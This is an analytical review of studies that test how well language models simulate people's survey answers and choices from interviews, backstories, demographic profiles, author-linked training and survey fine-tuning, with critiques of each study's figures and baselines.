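*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park and Bernstein, 2024) uses two-hour interviews, which contain much more than survey answers. An AI interviewed more than 1,000 Americans, who then completed surveys and experiments and repeated them at least two weeks later. The project became known under its earlier title, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*.

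The repeat sets the standard for the simulations, since no one can expect a model to match a person better than the person matches himself. The score is

agreement between simulation and person / agreement between the person's two sets of answers

*Identity from the Outside* (2026) reports that the interview-based simulations of individual people scored about 85% on the General Social Survey. Simulations built only from demographics scored about 70%. The score is the share of a person's answers that the simulation matches, divided by the share the person repeats when asked again. For example, a simulation that matches 68% of answers scores 85% if people repeat 80% of their own.

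The 15-point difference shows that a model can use a detailed account of a person, but not which part of that account helps. In a two-hour interview, people reveal their traits, their past and many of their opinions. Park and Bernstein checked the survey for questions that overlapped with the interview, which limits how often a simulation could repeat an opinion the person had already given.

The 70% for demographics is also hard to interpret without a baseline that gives everyone the most common answer. If people repeat 80% of their answers and the most common answer is right for 56% of people, that baseline would also score 70% (56/80).

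### Invented life stories

Interviews and questionnaires contain more facts than a list of traits, and they are also closer to the text a model learned from. Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues separated these two differences, though that was not their stated aim. In *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories* (2024), they replaced the list with a life story that a language model had made up.

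The researchers collected about 10,000 answers to the request "Tell me about yourself". One narrator recalls childhood dinners from a small paper bag and a mother who spent the grocery money on roses. The researchers had the model repeatedly answer demographic questions as each narrator to estimate traits such as age and education. They then matched each respondent in three Pew surveys with the narrator most likely to share that person's traits, and put both the story and those traits into the prompt.

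The story is about someone else, so it adds no facts about the respondent. If it improves predictions anyway, the model must have learned something about such people that the list alone didn't bring out. This would support the explanation that models learn more than they use.

Moon and colleagues tested two base models, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B. The table shows the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and human answers, which depends on how many answers would have to move, and how far, to make the two sets identical. The rows for trait lists use the better of two formats, and the last row compares two random halves of the human respondents.

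| | Food and medicine | Politics | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, trait list | 0.238 | 0.348 | 0.296 |
| Llama, matched life story | 0.227 | 0.313 | 0.288 |
| Mixtral, trait list | 0.260 | 0.359 | 0.237 |
| Mixtral, matched life story | 0.247 | 0.392 | 0.320 |
| Two halves of the human sample | 0.057 | 0.091 | 0.081 |

With Llama, the stories narrowed the gap between the trait list and the human standard by 4% to 14%. With Mixtral, they helped on one survey and hurt on the other two. In another version, a model wrote each story to fit a respondent's traits, which helped Mixtral on two surveys and made Llama worse on all three.

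Matching the story to the traits matters more than these differences. When Moon and colleagues gave Llama the right traits with a randomly chosen story, the distance on the first survey was 0.270, worse than for the list alone. The 18% improvement they highlight is the improvement of matched stories over these random ones. The experiment therefore only weakly supports the idea that prompting with a list of traits fails to reveal much of what a model has learned. Like other comparisons of whole populations, it also doesn't show whether the answers came from the right simulated people.

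### Detailed descriptions that added nothing

*Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) found that describing the audience made almost no difference for choices between designs. The study used 29 tests in which organisations had shown a total of 2,073 people alternative layouts, icons or texts and asked which they preferred. GPT-4.1 saw the same images, with prompts that either described the audience's age, gender, education, personality and other known features or described nobody in particular.

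The simulated choices differed significantly from the human ones in 44% of the 78 tasks when the model was given the detailed descriptions and in 46% when it was not. The measured size of the differences was also almost identical. With the descriptions, the favourite design in the simulation matched people's favourite in only 53% of tasks.

This is a real failure, but it is weak evidence about how well a model can use facts about one person. The descriptions covered a whole audience, and GPT-4.1 produced answers for 20 people at a time. When an organisation hadn't aimed its test at a particular group, Kuric and colleagues filled in the description with typical figures for internet users or the general population. Such a description contains nothing specific to the audience, so removing it should make little difference. The researchers also didn't measure whether age or personality predicted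 which designs people chose.

They also tried describing people one by one, and the results were much worse, with significant differences in 91% of tasks. The simulated people agreed with one another far too much, as in Gong and colleagues' experiment. All three researchers are affiliated with UXtweak, which supplied the data and lets companies test designs with real people, so an independent replication would be valuable.

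### Letting a model choose for someone

A personal assistant that picks films or books has to predict what its user would like, and it may have years of conversations to learn from. In *The Basic B\*\*\*\* Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) measured how distinctive people's choices were when a model made them, counting less popular options as more distinctive.

In the first study, GPT-4o chose between pairs of Facebook pages for 1,000 American users, who already followed both pages in each pair. Without information about the user, it tended to choose the more popular page, which made its selections 0.21 standard deviations less distinctive than random picks from the same pairs. When it was given the user's age, gender, ten other pages they followed and a summary of their posts, its selections were still less distinctive than random picks, but only by 0.08 standard deviations.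 Since users followed both pages in every pair, the study could not show whether GPT-4o chose the one they preferred.

The second study had a better human comparison, in which 348 people chose 10 to 15 films, books and podcasts from lists of 150, and GPT-5 mini chose from the same lists. When the model had no personal information, its choices were again much more popular than people's own. When it had a summary of a person's past ChatGPT conversations, its choices were more distinctive than that person's own by 0.74 standard deviations. So the claim that personalised assistants make choices less distinctive holds in the first study but not in the second. However, the items in the personalised selections were more alike than those people chose for themselves, although they were spread about as evenly across categories.

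Unusual choices are useful only if they go to the people who want them. Matz and colleagues checked whether people with more unusual tastes also received more unusual selections. When the model was given the summaries of past conversations, they mostly did not, so it seems to have made everyone's selection more unusual without identifying who wanted that. The match was much better when the model was given other films, books or podcasts that the person had just chosen, especially when it picked all its items at once. But the check compares only how unusual the two lists are, so a model could do well by picking obscure documentaries for someone who likes equally obscure horror films.

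## What changes when the model's training changes?

Interviews, questionnaires and life stories change the information a model is given about a person, but not the model itself. When a difference between groups of people is missing from a model's answers, changing its training can help show whether the model never learned the difference or learned it but doesn't use it. Researchers have compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions, shown models which texts come from the same author, and trained models on survey answers labelled with the respondents' traits.

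### How post-training could hide a group difference

Suppose pretraining has taught a model the two-group example perfectly, so that its base version says yes 70% of the time for young people and 50% for old people. In post-training, raters find yes the more acceptable answer and reward it equally, whatever profile the prompt contains. In a standard mathematical description of this training, the reward multiplies the odds of the approved answer by the same factor every time:

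odds of yes after training = odds of yes before training × factor

If the factor is 9, the odds for the young rise from 7:3 to 21:1, and the odds for the old from 1:1 to 9:1. The model then answers yes about 95% of the time for the young and 90% for the old, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to about 5. A researcher who collected 20 answers for each group would expect 19 and 18 yeses, and might conclude that the model has learned nothing about how answers vary with age. But the odds for the young are still 2.3 times the odds for the old, so anyone who reads the model's probabilities can recover the difference it learned.

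Post-training can also exaggerate a difference, because it tends to concentrate probability on one answer. If it cubed the odds, for example, the figure for the young would rise from 70% to 93% while the figure for the old stayed at 50%, which would more than double the gap. In both cases the answers change although the model has learned nothing new about either group.

### Eleven pairs of models

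Occhipinti and colleagues looked for such changes in ratings of tweets, Reddit comments and workplace emails. They took 43,402 ratings by 971 people from the data that Orlikowski and colleagues had combined. These people had judged how intimate, offensive or polite a text was on five-point scales. Occhipinti and colleagues tested 23 open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, including 11 base models and the instruction-tuned version of each. Every model rated the texts without a profile and again with profiles that stated one or two traits.

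The score compares the model's probabilities for the five ratings with the ratings that members of the group gave. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the model and the group are at opposite ends of the scale. Profiles raised the average score of the 11 base models by 0.014 and helped 10 of them. Profiles helped five of the 12 instruction-tuned models, hurt five and made no difference to two, so the average effect was close to zero.

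Base models spread their probability almost evenly over the five ratings, which can distort this score. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore also counted how often a model's most likely rating was the group's most common one. By this measure the base models gained 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points, and again 10 of 11 improved. They describe this as double the earlier gain, but the two figures are on different scales, so the larger number isn't evidence of a larger effect.

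Profiles helped base models on average for every group. They helped instruction-tuned models for white people, men, and people with a college degree or at most a high-school education, but hurt for Black and Asian people, women, and people with graduate degrees. Black annotators had the largest loss, 0.033 overall and 0.074 on offensiveness. The loss on offensiveness was 0.087 for Black women, but no minority group had a loss on politeness.

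The differences between the human groups are small enough to make it doubtful that pretraining taught the models about groups and post-training suppressed that knowledge, even though these results fit that explanation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average ratings of the racial and gender groups typically differed from the overall average by only 0.017, and by 0.052 at most. A model that already had the overall average right could therefore gain only about 0.017 by learning how the group averages differ, and a gain of 0.014 would be most of that.

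But without profiles, the models' politeness ratings for the emails were too low on average, at 0.38 compared with 0.58 from people. Closing 7% of that gap would raise the score by 0.014 without any knowledge of groups. Profiles raised the base models' politeness ratings for every racial and gender group, including Asian annotators, who rated the emails as less polite than average. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the gain on politeness came mainly from correcting a general underestimate.

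Comparing two groups removes this general shift. If a Black profile raises a model's ratings by 0.080 and a white profile lowers them by 0.026, the model's ratings for the two groups differ by 0.106, regardless of the starting rating. The table shows these differences, calculated from the average shifts in the paper. They are approximate because the groups didn't rate exactly the same texts.

| Rating | Comparison | People | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
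|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | Black minus white | 0.070 | 0.075 | 0.106 |
| Offensiveness | Asian minus white | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.036 |
| Offensiveness | Women minus men | −0.003 | 0.018 | 0.043 |
| Politeness | Black minus white | 0.029 | −0.032 | −0.048 |
| Politeness | Asian minus white | −0.026 | −0.007 | −0.022 |
| Politeness | Women minus men | −0.004 | 0.002 | −0.011 |
| Intimacy | Black minus white | 0.043 | 0.019 | 0.047 |
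| Intimacy | Asian minus white | −0.030 | 0.008 | 0.018 |
| Intimacy | Women minus men | 0.029 | 0.008 | 0.014 |

The base and instruction-tuned models get the direction right for the same four of the six racial gaps and wrong for the other two. The racial gaps average 0.046 in size for the instruction-tuned models, 0.030 for the base models and 0.036 for people. On these tasks, post-training seems to have enlarged the differences between groups, as it would if it had sharpened the answers. But these averages over all texts only show whether a group tends to give higher ratings, not whether a model can predict which comments offend one group more than another.

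The instruction-tuned models probably lost more from profiles because their scores without profiles were already 0.077 higher than the base models'. Base models initially rated offensiveness too high, and most profiles lowered their ratings towards the human ones, while instruction-tuned models' ratings tended to rise away from the human ones. The more a profile raised a model's offensiveness ratings, the more the model's score fell, with a correlation of −0.93.

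Part of the harm from profiles depends on the prompt's wording. In a second version of the prompt, the model stated the profile in an imitation interview, for instance by saying that it was white. Profiles then hurt the instruction-tuned models for all 16 groups, while the base models' results hardly changed. Also scoring each profile against the wrong group would show how much of the base models' 0.014 depends on naming the right group.

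### Showing a model which texts share an author

In ordinary pretraining, the nurse's about page and her complaint about night shifts are unrelated documents. Soni, Matero and colleagues (2022), in *Human Language Modeling*, proposed training that connects them. The model still predicts the next word, but it also has access to what the same person wrote before:

p(next word | earlier words in this text, the author's earlier texts)

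If the nurse gives her age once, the model can use it when it predicts all her later posts.

Soni and colleagues adapted GPT-2, a small OpenAI model, to read each person's posts in date order, in blocks of 1,024 tokens. After each block, the model updates a list of numbers that summarises the author so far, which affects how it reads the next block. They trained it on posts by about 96,000 Facebook and Twitter users and tested it on people whose posts were not in the training data.

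Linking the posts cut the model's perplexity from 48.5 to 26.1. Perplexity measures uncertainty about the next word, and a value of 26 is equivalent to choosing among 26 equally likely words. The comparison model had trained on the same posts one at a time, so some of the improvement may come from having more text as context, regardless of who wrote it.

The researchers then fine-tuned both models, training them further on a smaller set of examples for each task. The author-linked model was better at estimating people's age and openness to new ideas, and at recognising whether a tweet was positive or negative. It was also better at the task closest to opinions, deciding whether a tweet was for or against something such as atheism, feminism or legal abortion. It scored 71.1 out of 100 on this task, compared with 68.6 for the ordinary model.

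The model still scored 70.8 without any of the author's earlier tweets, keeping almost all of that improvement. Linked training seems to have made it slightly better at interpreting tweets in general. The model could also read the tweet in which the author expressed the opinion. That is a different task from predicting what someone of a certain age would think about abortion without such a tweet.

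### Adding authors' traits to pretraining

In *Comparing Pre-trained Human Language Models* (2024), Soni, Balasubramanian and colleagues added information about the writers, using Facebook posts by people who had given their age and completed a personality questionnaire. One version of the author-linked model learned to predict the writer's age as well as the next word, and another learned to predict the writer's score for openness.

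The extra task improved estimates of age, raising their correlation with real ages from 0.868 to 0.890, but it did not improve the handling of opinions. The model trained with ages scored 70.8 on the for-or-against task, compared with 71.1 for the author-linked model trained without them, and was slightly worse at predicting the next word. Even the earlier gain from 68.6 to 71.1 was not statistically significant in the test this study used.

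The comparison also included models trained to predict an author's age group without access to the author's other texts. These models and the author-linked model had to identify the topic of a single customer review and the age group of its writer. The author-linked model did better, but by less than one point on each measure.

A weak effect on opinions is not surprising, because these models were trained to recognise an author's age, not to predict text from a stated age. A developer could train a model to do the second task by putting a line such as "written by a woman of 52" before each post. The Facebook data include the ages needed for this experiment.

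*Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context* describes a larger author-linked model, based on Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained it on 889 million tokens by 117,656 authors, but adjusted only about 0.17% of the parameters to save computing power. They also trained a control version on the same texts without linking them by author. With a simple classifier added for each task, the author-linked model was better than the control at predicting the star ratings of four kinds of reviews and the age and occupation of bloggers. It did worse on the other two of the eight tasks, the for-or-against task (67.1 compared with 69.3) and recognising positive and negative tweets, although few of those tweets came with earlier ones by the same author.

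In the same study, the researchers prompted the instruction-tuned Llama to estimate bloggers' ages from their posts, and its estimates had a correlation of only 0.15 with the real ages. A simple classifier applied to the base model's internal states reached 0.85. Some of this difference arises because the classifier was trained on bloggers of known age, and the two results come from different versions of Llama. Still, the base model's internal states contained much more information about age than the instruction-tuned model's answers revealed.

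All three studies judged their models mainly by how well they classify texts and estimate traits. The studies show that linking texts can help a model recognise an author, but none directly tested whether it helps the model predict how preferences differ by age, income or faith.

### Training on survey answers with labels

Fine-tuning on survey answers is a direct way to teach a model how opinions vary with personal characteristics. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions of Public Opinions*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) argue that pretraining text rarely links a group to its opinions explicitly, and that surveys can supply those links. They collected 3,229 questions from Pew polls, with the answers of 22 American groups. The members of each group share one trait, such as living in the South, earning less than $30,000 or being a Republican.

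In training, researchers give the model a question and the name of a group, then adjust the model so that the probability it assigns to each answer moves towards the percentage of the group that gave that answer. Training on only the most common answer worked much worse, because it teaches the model that the whole group agrees.

Suh and colleagues tested four base models on about 500 questions from other Pew polls and 133 from the General Social Survey. The table shows the average distance between predicted and real answers, where lower is better. The prompting rows use the best of several prompts for each model.

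| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, prompting only | 0.173 | 0.170 | 0.153 | 0.138 |
| Pew, fine-tuned | 0.106 | 0.102 | 0.096 | 0.094 |
| General Social Survey, prompting only | 0.206 | 0.194 | 0.175 | 0.160 |
| General Social Survey, fine-tuned | 0.121 | 0.113 | 0.115 | 0.096 |

Fine-tuning reduced the error by 32% to 40% on the Pew questions and by 34% to 42% on the General Social Survey. The paper's headline figure of up to 46% is higher than its table supports. The remaining error is about three times what chance differences between samples of people would produce.

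The models also improved for groups that were not in the training data. The 22 training groups included no age groups, but the fine-tuned Llama 2 7B closed 45% of the gap between its original error and the human minimum for the four age groups, compared with 47% for the groups it had trained on.

Labelled examples can't have taught the model how young and old people differ, because it was trained on none from either group. If it got those differences right, it must have learned them mostly in pretraining, and fine-tuning only brought them out. But it may not have got them right. A model that learned only what Americans say on the whole would improve for every age group by a similar amount, and the paper has no average-only baseline to rule this out. Llama 2 7B had plenty of room for such an improvement. Before fine-tuning, its error on the Pew questions was 0.173, close to the 0.178 it would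 have got by giving every answer the same probability.

Suh and colleagues recognised this problem and checked whether the model's answers depended on the group in the prompt. Among real people, the further apart two groups are in education, the more their answers differ. Similarly, the fine-tuned model's predictions for one level of education were closer to the real answers of people with similar education than to those of people with very different education. The original model's predictions did not show this pattern.

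So the model had learned to use the label, at least for education. It had trained on only two of the six levels, people without a high-school diploma and people with at least a college degree, so it may have placed the other four between them. The original model's failure is only weak evidence that pretraining had taught it nothing, because it could hardly answer the questions for anyone.

Success of this kind shows that a language model can learn at least part of the mapping from labelled data. It doesn't show how much the model had already learned from pretraining text. A model may learn from the survey data that Republicans and Democrats disagree about guns, or it may have learned this in pretraining and learn from the survey data only how to express it as percentages. Training on a quarter of the data produced 72% to 78% of the total improvement. This is equally consistent with the models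 mainly learning how to answer and with their learning the average opinions of Americans first and the differences between groups later.

Post-training still affected results after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 2 7B put most of its probability on a single letter, such as A, and did worse than the base version. Fine-tuning spread its answers out and improved them a lot, but on the General Social Survey it still did clearly worse than the base version with the same fine-tuning.

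More survey data would help, but slowly. Suh and colleagues estimate that 25 times as much would bring Mistral's error on the Pew questions down to 0.07. Pew runs about 20 of these surveys a year, so collecting that many questions from this source alone would take more than 60 years. More data also wouldn't help much with individuals, since a model can't distinguish between people with identical demographic profiles, as *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) points out.

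### Questions that nobody had asked before

A model fine-tuned on old polls may do well on new ones because its training data included the new results. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, ruled this out by registering GPT-4.1's predictions for 22 questions before the 2026 Baltimore Area Survey began. They simulated the 1,271 people who had answered the previous year's survey and later compared the predictions with the answers of 1,161 new respondents. They also registered predictions from two fine-tuned versions, one trained on the 2025 survey and one on the 2024 survey.

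The table shows how well the predictions ranked the questions. For the comparisons between groups, the direction of a difference counts as well as its size. The last column shows how well one random half of the human respondents predicts the ranking in the other half.

| Ranking of questions by | Not fine-tuned | Fine-tuned on 2025 | Fine-tuned on 2024 | Two halves of the respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
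| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| City minus county residents | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Black minus white residents | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Full-time workers minus unemployed | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Conservatives minus liberals | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.35 |

GPT-4.1 predicted three of the four group differences fairly well without fine-tuning, although it is an instruction-tuned model and can't have seen the results. It still made some large errors. For example, it predicted that Black residents would keep their windows open for a much shorter time than white residents, but the real difference was small and in the opposite direction.

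These results are less informative about traits than they first appear, because each prompt contained the person's answers to 258 earlier questions as well as their demographic profile. GPT-4.1 could have worked out the differences between city and county residents from their answers about their neighbourhoods, without having learned from pretraining text how the two groups differ. Repeating the predictions with the profiles alone would separate the two sources.

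Fine-tuning made almost no difference to the rankings by race and employment. The employment ranking had little room to improve, since GPT-4.1 already predicted it about as well as half of the respondents did. The race ranking could have improved, but labelled answers from the same area did not help much. Suh and colleagues got much larger gains with models that started with poor predictions, so their models may have partly learned how to answer surveys at all.

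Ideology is the exception, but the result is hard to interpret. Many of the questions were about local matters such as shops, travel and windows, on which conservatives and liberals differed by only 0.15 standard deviations on average, so the human ranking is mostly noise. One fine-tuned version reached 0.54 and the other 0.11, but with so few questions, much of that difference could be due to chance.
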